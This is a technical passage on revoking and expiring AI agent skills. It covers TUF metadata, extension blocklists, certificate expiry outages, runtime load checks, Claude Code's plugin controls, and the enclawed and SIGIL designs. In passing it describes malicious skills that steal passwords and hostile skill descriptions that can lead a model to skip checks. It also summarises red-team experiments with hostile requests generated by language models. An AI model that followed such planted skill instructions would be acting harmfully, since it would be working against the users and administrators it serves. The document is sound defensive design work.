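Suppose a runtime has list 812 when the registry publishes list 813. If an attacker sends list 811, the runtime rejects it because its metadata has a lower number than the list it already has. If the attacker withholds list 813 and keeps sending the metadata for 812, the runtime detects nothing wrong until the timestamp expires. The expiry shows that its information is out of date, but not what it has missed. What the runtime should do when a check gets no answer is a separate decision. A new machine has no earlier number to compare, so an attacker can give it an old list, but only until that list's timestamp expires.

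TUF also limits the damage from a stolen key. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because the publisher uses it constantly and so has to keep it on an internet-connected server. A thief with only that key can hide new revocations by signing fresh timestamps for old metadata, but can't add or remove an entry. The key for the targets file can stay offline, and TUF can require signatures from several people, which a scheme with shared control over revocation would need.

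Other formats have some of these protections. According to Chromium's source code, the expiry date in a CRLSet is optional. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a signed manifest for each skill with a version number that can only go up. A runtime that has received version 5 would refuse version 4, which stops an attacker from bringing back an old release with a known flaw. But none of the manifest's five required fields is a date, so a runtime that never receives version 5 would have no sign that it had missed an update.

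### Blocklists for extensions and plugins

The closest working model for a skill recall is the blocklist for browser and code-editor extensions. Like skills, extensions are small packages from many publishers, and they keep working after the registry removes them. Firefox regularly downloads a blocklist from Mozilla and disables any installed extension on it. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, uninstalls extensions that Microsoft has listed as malicious. The user doesn't have to do anything or know about the problem in either case.

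Firefox's extension blocklist also uses a filter cascade. This is possible because the standard version of Firefox requires Mozilla's signature on extensions, which gives Mozilla a complete register of them, which skills lack. Mozilla also controls both the list and the browser that enforces it. For skills, several runtimes from competing companies may read the same folder, and each would have to adopt the list.

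One runtime, Claude Code, already has something similar. It can install plugins, which are packages that may contain skills, from marketplaces that anyone can set up. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that a marketplace is a file listing plugins and their sources, and that Claude Code normally copies an installed plugin to a cache on the user's machine. SchemaStore, a public collection of descriptions of configuration files, includes a marketplace setting called `forceRemoveDeletedPlugins`. If the marketplace's owner turns it on, Claude Code uninstalls any plugin that the owner has removed from the list and flags the removal for users. If an organisation turns off skills altogether, Anthropic also removes the ones it had already synced to employees' copies of Claude Code.

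The marketplace setting reaches installed copies, but it has several weaknesses as a recall mechanism. It depends on the marketplace's owner, who may be the attacker. It identifies plugins by name, not by digest, so it can't target one bad version. It also uninstalls a plugin when its entry is missing, so removing an old plugin's entry to tidy up has the same effect as removing one for malware. The marketplace file has no field for a signature or an expiry date, so if something prevents the file from refreshing, a machine can't tell from the file that it is out of date.

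The setting is also specific to Claude Code. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* describes a common plugin format for different runtimes, but the format leaves installation, distribution and policy to each runtime. Removal could therefore work only in Claude Code, even for a plugin that runs in every runtime supporting the format.

### Proposals for skill revocation

Several published designs cover part of what a skill recall needs, but two deal with agents' identities or permissions rather than skills.

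| Design | What it revokes | How a machine finds out | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pico | A signed skill | Queries an address in the signed record at installation | No check after installation |
| *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* | A skill in its registry | Queries the registry at every use | The registry can see every use |
| Clawdentity | An agent's identity | Refreshes a signed list every 300 seconds by default | Does not cover skills |
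| Schrock | Permission for an agent's action | Receives a signed statement from any source | Does not cover skills |
| ClawHub's verdict lookup | A published skill version | Sends a list of installed versions | A program has to ask, and ClawHub learns what is installed |

Pico had not yet built the revocation service when the proposal came out. The design is also vulnerable to stolen keys. The publisher signs the record that contains the revocation address, so a thief with the publisher's key can sign a new record that points to the thief's own server, which would never report a revocation. The runtime should instead get the address from its own settings or from the registry.

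*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes an equivalent of OCSP for skills. Whenever an agent needs a skill, a component run by the AI provider looks it up in a registry, and skills can reach the model only through this component. A revocation could therefore take effect the next time an agent needs the skill. But the registry's operator could see how often people use each skill, and the name of a skill for preparing an asylum claim or a bankruptcy filing can reveal more than a web address does. The registry would also have to stay online for any skill to work.

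Keeping skills on a server avoids having to send revocations to every machine that holds a copy. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep, a system that writes skills from records of an agent's past work. If someone deletes one of those records, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable immediately, because agents look the skills up in Zep's store.

Clawdentity's *Revocation Model* has the most useful structure. The registry signs a list of revoked agents. Proxies, the servers that pass on agents' requests, keep a copy and refresh it every five minutes. Replacing the agent identifiers with skill digests would produce most of a working scheme, and TUF's version numbers and expiry dates would protect it against old lists.

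*Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a different format, a single signed statement that anyone can verify offline. It could reach a machine by email or on a USB stick, which would help on networks that block the usual list. The statement can prove that something has been revoked, but a machine that hasn't received one can't assume that the thing is still valid, so the format can only supplement a regular list.

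### Adding up the delay

The time between a bad skill's release and its recall on a given machine is a sum:

*total delay = detection + decision + publication + polling*

Detection is the time until someone notices the problem. Decision is the time to confirm it and agree to revoke. Publication covers signing the list and getting it onto the servers, including any time caches keep serving the old version. Polling is the wait until the machine next checks, which is half the interval between checks on average and the whole interval at worst.

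Detection is often the longest part of the delay. Li and colleagues report that the July 2026 campaign on skills.sh ran throughout the month and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. Once notified, the hosting platforms acted within a day. Suppose detection takes 20 days, the decision 12 hours and publication one hour. If machines check for revocations daily, the total delay is at most 21 days and 13 hours. Checking every five minutes instead would shorten that maximum by less than 5%.

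Frequent checks make more difference once someone has found the problem. In the same example, they cut the worst-case delay after detection from 37 hours to about 13. That can protect many users who installed the skill but haven't run it yet, though not those whose passwords it has already stolen.

TUF's small timestamp file lets machines check for revocations often with little traffic. If the file is 500 bytes and a million machines check it every hour, each machine downloads 12 kB a day and the servers handle about 280 requests a second. Checking every five minutes raises that to 144 kB and about 3,300 requests a second. Either rate is far below what Let's Encrypt handled for OCSP. An hourly check is a sensible default because it adds at most an hour of delay, and the decision to revoke will probably take longer than that. Employers who want faster protection could run their own copy of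 the list and check it every few minutes.

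## Setting an expiry date

A revocation protects only the machines that receive it, and an attacker who controls a machine's network connection can hide it. An expiry date protects a machine even if no message arrives, because the runtime refuses the skill after that date unless someone has renewed it. The people in charge can therefore recall the skill by not renewing it, and the attacker can't forge a renewal to keep it running.

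The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules, makes the same case for web certificates in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The ballot argues that revocation is unreliable because it depends on an authority revoking the certificate promptly and on browsers obtaining accurate information about it. Browsers enforce expiry dates much more reliably because the date is already in the certificate.

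### Expiry of skills, certificates and metadata

A signed skill can involve three different expiry dates.

| What expires | Who renews it | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| The skill | The publisher, the registry or another party the runtime trusts | The runtime refuses that skill |
| The signing certificate | The certificate authority | The publisher can't make new valid signatures; old ones may survive if they have a trusted timestamp |
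| The registry's metadata, such as TUF's timestamp file | The registry | The runtime knows that its revocation list may be out of date |

The signing certificate's expiry date is a poor way to retire a skill. Timestamped signatures remain valid after that date, and without timestamps every skill signed under the certificate stops working on the same day.

The skill's own expiry date should not go in SKILL.md, because each renewal would then change the root digest, as the details added by `gh skill` do. A separate signed statement that gives the root digest and the new date allows renewal without changing the digest.

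### How long a recalled skill keeps working

Suppose a registry renews a skill every *V* days (the validity period), just as the old date runs out, and a machine receives renewals but no revocation list. If the registry decides to recall the skill, the skill keeps working on that machine until the current period ends. That takes about *V* days if the decision comes right after a renewal, almost no time if it comes just before the next one, and *V*/2 days on average if it comes at a random moment.

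| Validity period | Average further use | Longest further use | Renewals per skill per year | Renewal outage that disables every skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 365 | 1 day |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 52 | 7 days |
| 47 days | 23.5 days | 47 days | About 8 | 47 days |
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 365 days | 1 | 365 days |

In every row, the longest further use equals the outage. A runtime that gets no renewal can't distinguish a recalled skill from a registry failure, so a shorter period removes bad skills sooner but also gives the registry less time to repair a fault. If renewal dates are spread evenly, half of all skills will have stopped working *V*/2 days into an outage.

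A sensible registry would renew skills early, so that a short outage doesn't make them lapse. If it renews *m* days before the old expiry date, a recalled skill keeps working for between *m* and *V* more days, or (*V* + *m*)/2 on average. For example, a registry could issue seven-day renewals every five days. No skill would then lapse in the first two days of an outage, but a recalled skill would keep working for an average of 4.5 days instead of 3.5, and the registry would have to renew each skill 73 times a year instead of 52.

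Renewing signatures takes little computing power. A registry with a million skills and a seven-day expiry period would make fewer than two signatures a second. Reviewing a million skills every week would take far more work, so most renewals would have to be automatic. Expiry therefore does not help find bad skills, and the time needed to detect one and decide to recall it must be added to the figures in the table.

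### Shorter lifetimes for web certificates

Web certificates are moving towards shorter lifetimes. McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week. If someone steals a site's private key, visitors whose browsers miss the revocation are at risk until the certificate expires, up to 90 days for an ordinary Let's Encrypt certificate. The 160-hour certificates are optional because many site owners haven't fully automated their renewals. Let's Encrypt also plans to cut its default from 90 days to 45 over the next few years.

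Frequent renewal requires more issuing capacity. Schneier on Security's *Short-Lived Certificates Coming to Let's Encrypt* (2024) quotes the certificate authority as saying it is preparing for the possibility of issuing 20 times as many certificates.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* cut the maximum lifetime of certificates from publicly trusted authorities from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. The limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029. By then, an authority will also have to confirm that the applicant controls the web address if its last check is more than ten days old, so a renewal will usually involve a new check. A skill registry could similarly use each renewal to confirm that the publisher's account is in good standing and to run its current scanners on the files.

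The schedule passed with votes from 25 certificate authorities and all four participating browser makers. Nobody voted against it, but five authorities abstained. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes one of them, the Taiwanese authority TWCA, which feared that sites without automated renewal might give up encrypted connections. Skill publishers could similarly choose not to sign their work, and they would lose little as long as runtimes accept unsigned skills.

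The forum also makes revocation optional for short-lived certificates, which don't need to contain the address of a revocation service. An authority normally has to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that someone has stolen its key. The maximum lifetime for this exemption was ten days at first and has been seven days since 15 March 2026, so Let's Encrypt's 160-hour certificates qualify.

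The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) explains that the original ten-day limit matched the longest time a revocation list or an OCSP answer could remain valid. A browser with a stored "good" answer could already accept a revoked certificate for up to ten days, so a certificate that expired within ten days was no riskier.

That reasoning applies only partly to skills. A skill that steals passwords can do its damage the first time it runs, and a revocation list that machines check every hour can stop it days before a seven-day expiry would. A recall scheme should use expiry as a backstop for machines that don't receive the list.

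### Outages at Mozilla, Google and Logitech

Expiry can also disable software that has nothing wrong with it. The largest of three well-documented cases involved Firefox, which accepts only add-ons that Mozilla has signed. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), each add-on has its own certificate, but nearly all of them depended on one intermediate certificate to link them to Mozilla's root. The intermediate certificate expired early on 4 May 2019, and most of Firefox's more than 15,000 add-ons stopped working. Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* puts the share of users with add-ons at 40 to 50%. Each copy of Firefox rechecked its add-ons about once a day, so the failures spread over 24 hours.

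Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) found in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that Mozilla knew its intermediate signing certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement. The teams that ran the signing servers saw no urgency because they believed Firefox ignored the dates on signing certificates. After an earlier outage, Firefox did ignore the dates on add-ons' individual certificates, but a shared code library still checked the date on the intermediate one.

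Signing every add-on again would have taken too long, and users would have had to update some of them by hand. Mozilla instead made a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so the existing signatures became valid again. An engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla keeps its root key offline. Mozilla began sending out the certificate less than nine hours after it learned of the problem, using a system built for research studies. That system did not reach Android users, people who had opted out of studies, or very old versions of Firefox. Mozilla released its last fix on 24 May. Some users permanently lost data that their add-ons had stored.

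Mozilla handled the next expiry better. Recent versions of Firefox were already prepared when a root certificate expired on 14 March 2025. Mozilla's *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) had warned add-on developers that users of older versions would lose their add-ons until they updated Firefox.

That same week, Google's second-generation Chromecasts, which play video from a phone on a television, began to fail with an "untrusted device" error. Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* traces the error to an intermediate certificate that expired on 9 March 2025 after ten years. The Chromecast Audio failed too. Google (2025) began sending out a fix on 13 March and expected it to reach all users the next day. Owners who had already tried a factory reset needed a separate update to Google's phone app to set up their Chromecasts again, and that update reached everyone on 20 March.

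An expired certificate disabled Logitech's Options+ and G HUB, the programs that Mac users need to customise its mice and keyboards. According to PC Gamer, Logitech had renewed the certificate on 5 January 2021, and it expired on 6 January 2026. Logitech (2026) explained that the programs could not run without a valid certificate and that the fault had also stopped their built-in updater, so users had to find and install the fix themselves. Windows users were not affected. iClarified's *Logitech Releases Fix After Certificate Expiration Breaks Options+ and G HUB* (2026) reports that the first fix covered only the four most recent versions of macOS. Companies that used Logitech's offline installer also had to wait for a new one.

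Mozilla's certificate had lasted two years, Logitech's five and Google's ten, so none of the three companies replaced these certificates routinely. This favors short expiry periods, since a registry that renews skills every week will soon find out if the process doesn't work. But weekly renewal also has many more chances to fail, and leaves less time to recover.

A skill scheme can borrow some precautions from these cases. The runtime's updater should not depend on the same certificate as the skills, or one lapse could disable both the skills and the means of repairing them. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks on test machines to future dates, which would show what an expiry will break. The scheme's operators also need to decide beforehand whether they will ever suspend expiry checks. Before it had a repair ready, Mozilla stopped Firefox from rechecking signatures. That spared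 users whose add-ons still worked, but in a skill scheme the same step would keep recalled skills running.

### Who should renew a skill

Mozilla, Google and Logitech were all able to issue a repair, but many skills come from individuals who may lose interest, change jobs or die. If only the author can renew a skill, it will stop working for everyone soon after that happens. That may be reasonable for a skill with scripts that rely on outside packages, because such scripts need maintenance. But a page of instructions for formatting meeting notes can stay useful for years, and users who keep losing such skills will look for a way to turn expiry off.

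Renewal by the author also fails against the most dangerous skills, because a malicious author will keep renewing, and so will a thief who has the author's key. Someone willing to recall the skill, such as the registry, should therefore renew it instead. The registry can also keep renewing an abandoned skill as long as nobody finds a problem with it, so the author doesn't have to stay reachable.

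Like TUF's timestamp key, the renewal key has to be on an internet-connected server, so it should only be able to extend the dates of skills that their publishers have already signed. A thief could then keep a recalled skill valid on machines that don't receive the revocation list, but couldn't release a new skill.

Fetching renewals raises the same privacy problem as OCSP. A user with 20 skills, each renewed every seven days, would send the registry about 1,000 requests a year, each naming an installed skill. The registry could instead publish one signed list of every skill it still renews, but for a million skills the digests alone would take 32 MB. Splitting the list by the first two characters of each digest would produce 256 parts of about 125 kB each. The runtime would download the part it needs, and the registry would learn only that the user has at least one of about 3,900 skills.

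Skills that people write for themselves or copy from a Git address have no registry to renew them. An employer could renew the ones its staff use, and individuals could approve their own. The runtime should tie that approval to the skill's digest. If the runtime let skills without an expiry date run indefinitely, attackers would leave the date out.

Anyone who controls a computer can set back its clock, as users did in all three outages. Cult of Mac reports that changing a Mac's date to 5 January got Logitech's program working again. Android Authority's *Here's how you can fix Chromecast authentication errors before Google does* (2025) suggests setting the phone's date to 8 March when setting up a Chromecast after a factory reset. In Firefox, changing the date only partly worked. According to a bug report in Ubuntu's *All plugins disabled due to expired cert* (2019), users could install add-ons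 again, but the ones Firefox had already disabled were not restored.

A runtime can make it harder to avoid expiry by setting the clock back if it stores the latest date found in signed metadata and rejects any clock that shows an earlier one. A determined owner can still delete that record or modify the runtime. Expiry can therefore stop a dangerous skill from running on the machines of people who don't know about the danger or don't care, but not on the machine of someone who wants to keep it.

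For most skills, an expiry period of about 47 days with a renewal every 23 days seems a reasonable starting point. The registry could then be offline for three weeks without disabling any skills. A machine that never received the revocation list would keep a recalled skill for 35.5 days on average, which is slow but much better than keeping it indefinitely. An employer could choose a shorter period for skills that handle passwords or payments.

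### Expiry fields in published skill schemes

None of the skill-signing schemes described so far defines an expiry date for the skill itself, and neither does the Agent Skills format. SchemaPin, another scheme for signing skill folders, has an `expires_at` field in an early version of its 1.4 release. A publisher sets it by choosing how long the signature should last, and by default the signature doesn't expire. SchemaPin leaves its signature file out of the folder's digest, so a publisher can renew a skill without changing the digest that lockfiles and recall notices use.

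After a skill's expiry date, SchemaPin's verifier returns a warning but still accepts the signature. This lets people keep using an abandoned skill they depend on, but it means expired malware will run unless the runtime has a stricter rule. The publisher also signs the expiry date, so a malicious publisher can extend it at will. To use the expiry date for recalls, a runtime would have to reject skills that trigger the warning and require a second signature from a registry or employer.

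## Making the runtime refuse unsigned or revoked skills

Signatures, revocations and expiry dates have no effect until a runtime enforces them. The runtime is the right place to do this because it loads the skill's text into the model's context and usually starts the skill's scripts.

The runtime should refuse both unsigned and revoked skills, because each rule stops an attack that the other doesn't. An attacker can evade the revocation of a skill's digest by changing one byte, but the altered copy then fails the signature check. A malicious publisher can sign a skill that passes that check, but the runtime can still refuse it if a revocation names the publisher.

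### Five times to check a skill

| Time of check | What gets past it |
|---|---|
| Installation | Skills revoked or edited later, and folders that someone copied in without an installer |
| Update | The same, for any skill that nobody updates |
| Session start | Revocations and edits that arrive while the session is open |
| Activation | Hostile text in the description, which the model has already read, and scripts edited after activation |
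| Each script run | Harmful instructions that need no script |

Skills are easiest to check at installation, because the machine is online and the user is already waiting. But most recalled skills were acceptable when people installed them, so a runtime that checks only at installation will miss nearly all of them. OpenClaw checks community skills before installation and updates, so it has the same gap for skills that users never update.

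Session start is the most important time to check, because that is when the runtime gives the model the description of every installed skill. But an agent that runs continuously may go weeks without starting a new session, so the runtime should also check its loaded skills against each new revocation list as it arrives.

The later checks take little time. Workloft's daily scan took about six seconds for 60 packages, or a tenth of a second each, and activation involves only one skill. Checking again before a script runs matters because any program with the user's privileges can edit the script after the model has read SKILL.md.

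The runtime should move a refused skill's folder somewhere the agent has no permission to read. If the runtime only hides the skill from the model's list, the model may still open its SKILL.md with other tools. An administrator can restore the moved files if the revocation was a mistake.

### The load decision

The pseudocode below combines the checks. The `record` is the skill's signature file, and the `renewal` is the separate signed statement that extends its expiry date.

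```
may_load(folder, record, revocations, renewal, now):
    if record is missing:
        refuse "unsigned"
    root = digest of all files in folder
    if root differs from record.root:
        refuse "files differ from the signed version"
    if record.signature is invalid:
        refuse "invalid signature"
    if record.signer is not a trusted publisher:
        refuse "unknown publisher"
    if revocations cover root, record.version or record.signer:
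        refuse "revoked", and show the reason
    if no valid renewal for root extends past now:
        refuse "expired"
    load exactly the files that produced root
```

A skill must pass every test to load, so the order of the tests affects which message the user sees but not which skills load. If users can override the "unsigned" or "unknown publisher" message, the runtime should check whether the skill has been revoked before it shows either one. Otherwise someone could approve known malware without learning that it is on the revocation list.

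The last line guards against the files changing between the check and the load. A runtime that computes the digest and then reads the folder again could load different bytes. It can avoid this by copying the files to a place the agent can't write to, checking the copy and loading from it.

The runtime's own code has to decide whether to refuse a skill, because a model that has already read a hostile description may follow it and skip the check.

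### Signed manifests with declared permissions

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* describes a runtime that treats every skill as untrusted code until someone has verified its behaviour. The design comes from the company Enclawed, whose open-source runtime, enclawed, is the reference implementation.

Each skill has a signed manifest with five required fields: a sensitivity label, the capabilities the skill needs, the signer, a version number and a verification level. A capability is a type of action, such as reading files under a certain path, contacting a certain server or making a payment. The invoice-check skill would declare that it reads invoices and starts one script.

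At start-up, the runtime takes seven steps for each skill:

1. Check that the manifest has all its required fields and no unknown ones.
2. Find the signer in a list of trusted keys.
3. Check the signature against the manifest and the skill's contents.
4. Check that the signer may sign skills with that sensitivity label.
5. Check that the user has clearance for that label.
6. Check that the signer may claim that verification level.
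7. Register the declared capabilities with a gate that later controls the agent's actions.

If any step fails, the runtime logs the failure and does not load the skill. It also rejects an older manifest once it has seen a newer one for the same skill.

A valid signature alone gives a skill little freedom. The skill's verification level determines how often a person must approve actions that the runtime can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a remote file.

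| Level | Evidence | Declared actions that can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | A valid signature only | A person approves each one |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill | Allowed and logged |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with hostile agents | Allowed and logged; the runtime compares the log with what changed |
| Formal | A program has checked a proof of the skill's limits | The same as for Tested |

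The levels exist because people who see too many approval requests start to accept them without reading them. The paper is less clear about undeclared actions. One part has the gate deny them outright, while another has it send them to a person for approval. For a recall, outright denial is safer, since a user who trusts a skill may approve whatever it asks for.

The main experiment tested whether the runtime's log matched what happened to a set of files. Across 27,000 runs, groups of two to eight simulated agents tried to delete or alter up to 200 files. In four of the five scenarios, the experimenter planted a fault, such as a file change that bypassed the gate or a log entry for a change that never happened. Comparing the log with the files caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. This was a fairly easy test, because the faults were mismatches between the log and the files,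 which is what the comparison looks for.

A second experiment used ten families of language models to generate 9,724 requests, about half of them hostile. An unprotected runtime blocked none. The open-source version of enclawed blocked 76.3% of the hostile requests and no legitimate ones. A version with an extra behaviour monitor blocked 80.2% of the hostile requests but also 0.6% of the legitimate ones. According to the paper, the attacking model had failed to produce a working attack in the cases that were missed.

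Neither experiment measured how well the seven steps keep bad skills out, and the paper gives no figure for how long they take. The paper also acknowledges that comparing the log with the files can't detect harmful content written to an approved file, or data sent out through a hidden channel.

The seven steps include no revocation list. An administrator could remove a publisher's key from the trusted list, and step 2 would then reject that publisher's skills at the next start-up. The administrator can't do this during a session, because the runtime locks the list to stop an attacker from adding a key. The paper proposes evicting a revoked signer's skills the next time the agent tries to act, but leaves the method as an open problem.

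The paper left the "formal" level as a future goal. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), a companion paper by the same author, proposes a way to reach it. The skill carries a proof that its actions stay within its declared capabilities, and the runtime rechecks this proof at start-up, so the runtime doesn't have to trust whoever produced the proof. One part of the method analyses the skill's scripts without running them. Another restricts the model's requests to a fixed set of types, so a program can search every short sequence of requests. With ten declared capabilities and eight requests, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences to check.

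Such a proof would narrow what a skill can do but not remove the need for recalls. A skill that declares access to passwords and the network could steal passwords without exceeding its limits, and a tax skill that uses the wrong rate could still have a valid proof.

### Fetching each skill from a registry

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* describes SIGIL, a registry-based design in which the model can choose which skill to request, but the AI provider's loader controls whether to release it. Skills can reach the model only through this loader.

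Before a skill enters the registry, at least five auditors put down a deposit and vote on whether it is safe. Votes count in proportion to each auditor's reputation, and the skill needs 60% of the weighted vote to pass. Auditors on the losing side forfeit money. The registry then stores the skill with its audit report and a list of the permissions it needs. Any change to the skill's files creates a new version, which needs a new audit.

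The registry runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single operator can secretly alter. According to the paper, a trusted operator could instead run the same protocol on a tamper-evident database. Publishers can also encrypt a skill, or keep the file on their own machine and register only its digest, which the loader then recomputes at every use.

SIGIL also limits what skills can do together. If an agent loads one skill allowed to read files and another allowed to use the network, it could combine them to leak data. By default, the loader allows only the permissions that all loaded skills share and asks the user about the rest.

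The evaluation used 1,023 skills from ClawHub, GitHub and other sources, 723 of them malicious. The audit committee in this test was six scanning tools with equal votes, not people with money at stake. It missed 1.5% of the malicious skills and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the harmless ones.

Most skills on a real registry are harmless, so with those error rates the committee would reject more harmless skills than malicious ones. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 2% are malicious, the share that *ClawdPwned* found on ClawHub. The committee would catch 197 of the 200 malicious skills but also reject about 443 harmless ones. Rejected publishers would need a quick way to appeal, or they would move to a registry with no audits.

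The loader did better at detecting altered files. The researchers made 250 modified copies of 50 clean skills, and the loader blocked all of them, as any correct comparison of digests should. When they submitted the same modified skills as updates, the audit rejected 95.1%. SIGIL missed one of ten scenarios involving combinations of skills, because the harmful actions stayed within the permissions the skills shared.

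Querying the registry took 79 milliseconds on average for one skill and 86 for a batch of fifteen, and 99% of queries took less than 100. The paper's claim that SIGIL adds at most 7 milliseconds refers only to the difference between these averages. Even 100 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model usually takes to answer. Audits require more computation, and the scanning tools that use a language model needed between about 35,000 and 419,000 tokens each on average.

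SIGIL's recall rules need more work. If an approved skill turns out to be malicious, the auditors who approved it lose money and reputation, which may make them more careful but doesn't stop the skill. The loader releases whatever the registry lists as approved, so someone must also be able to withdraw that approval quickly. When a skill is updated, the old version stays available until auditors approve its replacement. This avoids interruptions in normal use, but it would also keep a dangerously defective version running until the auditors had voted on the fix.

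The guarantee also requires that skills reach the model only through the loader. An AI provider can ensure this in a cloud service, but an agent on a laptop can usually read other files directly. AI providers would have to build the loader into their own runtimes before SIGIL could protect anyone.

### What Claude Code enforces now

Claude Code has several controls that an employer could use in a recall. An administrator sets most of them through managed settings, which users can't override.

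| Control | When it applies | Effect on an installed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Commit or archive pin in a marketplace | When Claude Code fetches the plugin | None |
| `strictKnownMarketplaces` and `blockedMarketplaces` | When a user adds a marketplace, or installs or updates a plugin | Stops updates |
| A plugin set to `false` in managed `enabledPlugins` | When Claude Code loads plugins | Turns that plugin off |
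| `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` | When Claude Code loads skills | Stops hand-placed and project skills from loading |
| `forceRemoveDeletedPlugins` | After a plugin leaves the marketplace's list | Uninstalls the plugin |

A marketplace can pin each plugin to a Git commit or, for a zip archive, to a SHA-256 digest. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks every archive download against the digest and refuses to install a file that doesn't match. This check doesn't protect the copy in the user's cache from later edits.

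The marketplace allowlist and blocklist also work best before installation. According to Anthropic's settings reference, Claude Code checks them when someone adds a marketplace and when it installs, updates or refreshes plugins. The reference does not list a check at session start, so a plugin from a newly blocked marketplace seems to keep loading, and the block also stops it from receiving a corrected version. In a recall, an administrator should turn off the plugin as well as block its source.

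A marketplace owner who removes a plugin can use the `forceRemoveDeletedPlugins` setting to uninstall it for existing users, according to SchemaStore's description. The owner can also record the removal in a list called `renames`. Claude Code then drops the plugin from each affected user's settings the next time they start it, and shows them a notice. It can't do this for a plugin that an administrator enabled through managed settings.

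Both methods depend on Claude Code having the latest marketplace file. Anthropic turns automatic updates on by default for most of its own marketplaces but off for third-party ones, so users of a third-party marketplace may not receive the removal until they refresh it manually. Removing the whole marketplace is more drastic but more certain, because Claude Code then uninstalls every plugin that came from it.

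None of these controls compares an installed skill's files with a signed digest or a revocation list at the start of a session. An employer could build part of this check with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at set points, such as before each shell command. A hook could recompute a script's digest, look it up in the employer's revocation list and block the command if it finds a match. Users can't remove hooks set in managed settings.

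New settings may also arrive too late for a session that is starting. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* explains that Claude Code normally starts without waiting for remote settings. With `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` turned on, it waits for them and exits if it can't fetch them.

Other runtimes that read the same skills need separate controls. Codex takes administrators' rules from its own file, `requirements.toml`, and an employer whose staff also use GitHub Copilot would have to block the skill in Copilot too. OpenClaw's Chinese manual page on plugins, *插件*, lists commands to disable, update and uninstall a plugin, but a person or a management script has to run them on each machine.

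### Skills that arrive without an installer

The runtime examines whatever is in the folder when it decides whether to load a skill, so the check also covers skills that a user copied in by hand or received with a project's repository.

Claude Code's `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` setting is blunter. When an administrator uses it to lock skills, Claude Code stops loading skills from the user's home folder, from projects and from those synced through the user's Claude account. Skills from marketplace plugins and skills the administrator supplies still load. Together with a marketplace allowlist, this blocks most unapproved skills on an employer's machines, but it also disables every harmless skill that employees wrote for themselves.

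Claude Code downloads the skills a user has enabled on their Claude account, so if someone deletes only the local copy of a skill, the next sync can restore it. Someone also has to turn the skill off in the account.

### Pinned skills and missed updates

A corrected version doesn't reach users who have pinned the old one. In Claude Code, other existing users can also miss the fix if the plugin declares a version number and the publisher forgets to raise it. Claude Code uses that number to detect changes, so these users keep the defective copy even if they have automatic updates turned on.

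Companies can also build plugins into container images, which are ready-made copies of a software environment. Claude Code uses those plugins in place and doesn't update them automatically, so a recalled version stays in use until someone rebuilds the image or disables the plugin.

A runtime should treat revocation separately from updating. Pinning a skill to a version can reasonably hold back new features, but it should not exempt the skill from the revocation check.

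### Instructions in a running session

When Claude Code updates a plugin, an open session keeps the version it has already loaded. The user sees a notice and can run `/reload-plugins` to switch to the new version. If reloading would discard stored work that makes the conversation cheaper, Claude Code may warn the user and leave the change pending.

Reloading leaves the old skill's text in the conversation. Deleting that text would not be enough, because the model may have copied the instructions into a plan or a summary. The safest response to a malware revocation is to stop the agent from acting, save the user's own work and start a new session. For a minor defect, a warning would usually be enough.

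### Changes that remain after removal

Instructions that a skill wrote into files such as CLAUDE.md remain after the skill is removed, and an agent with long-term memory could also have stored them in that memory.

A malicious skill that can edit the user's Claude Code settings could add a hook that runs a command whenever a session starts, or register another marketplace and enable a plugin from it. Uninstalling the skill would leave both changes in place, so the settings files are also worth checking. An administrator can limit the damage by setting `allowManagedHooksOnly`, which stops hooks in users' own settings from running.

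A recall notice should list the changes that investigators have seen a skill make, so that people know which files to inspect. In a Git repository, comparing the current files with a version from before the installation will show what changed. Elsewhere, a log is more useful. The runtime in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* records every action it can't undo and links the entries so that later tampering is visible. It holds other changes in a buffer and can reverse them before they take effect, but the buffer won't help if the recall comes a month later.

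Some effects are outside the machine. If a skill has stolen a password, the owner has to change it, and nobody can take back an email the agent has sent.

### Home-made skills

The main objection to refusing unsigned skills is that much of the format's appeal is that anyone can write a skill in a text editor. Someone who writes a page of instructions for formatting meeting notes should not need a certificate to use it. If the rule is too inconvenient, people will turn it off and lose its protection against malware.

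*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes letting owners sign their own skills with a key that only their runtime trusts. The skill can then load without outside approval, but until someone verifies it, a person still has to approve any action the runtime can't undo. This works well for a skill that only reads and summarises files, but a skill that sends dozens of emails a day would produce the constant approval requests that the paper warns about.

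SIGIL registers the digest of a private skill while the file stays on its owner's machine. The owner still has to send the contents to the auditors and pay for the audit, and any edit requires another one. That is too much work and expense for a personal skill that its author changes every few days, and some private skills contain information that an employer would not want outside auditors to see.

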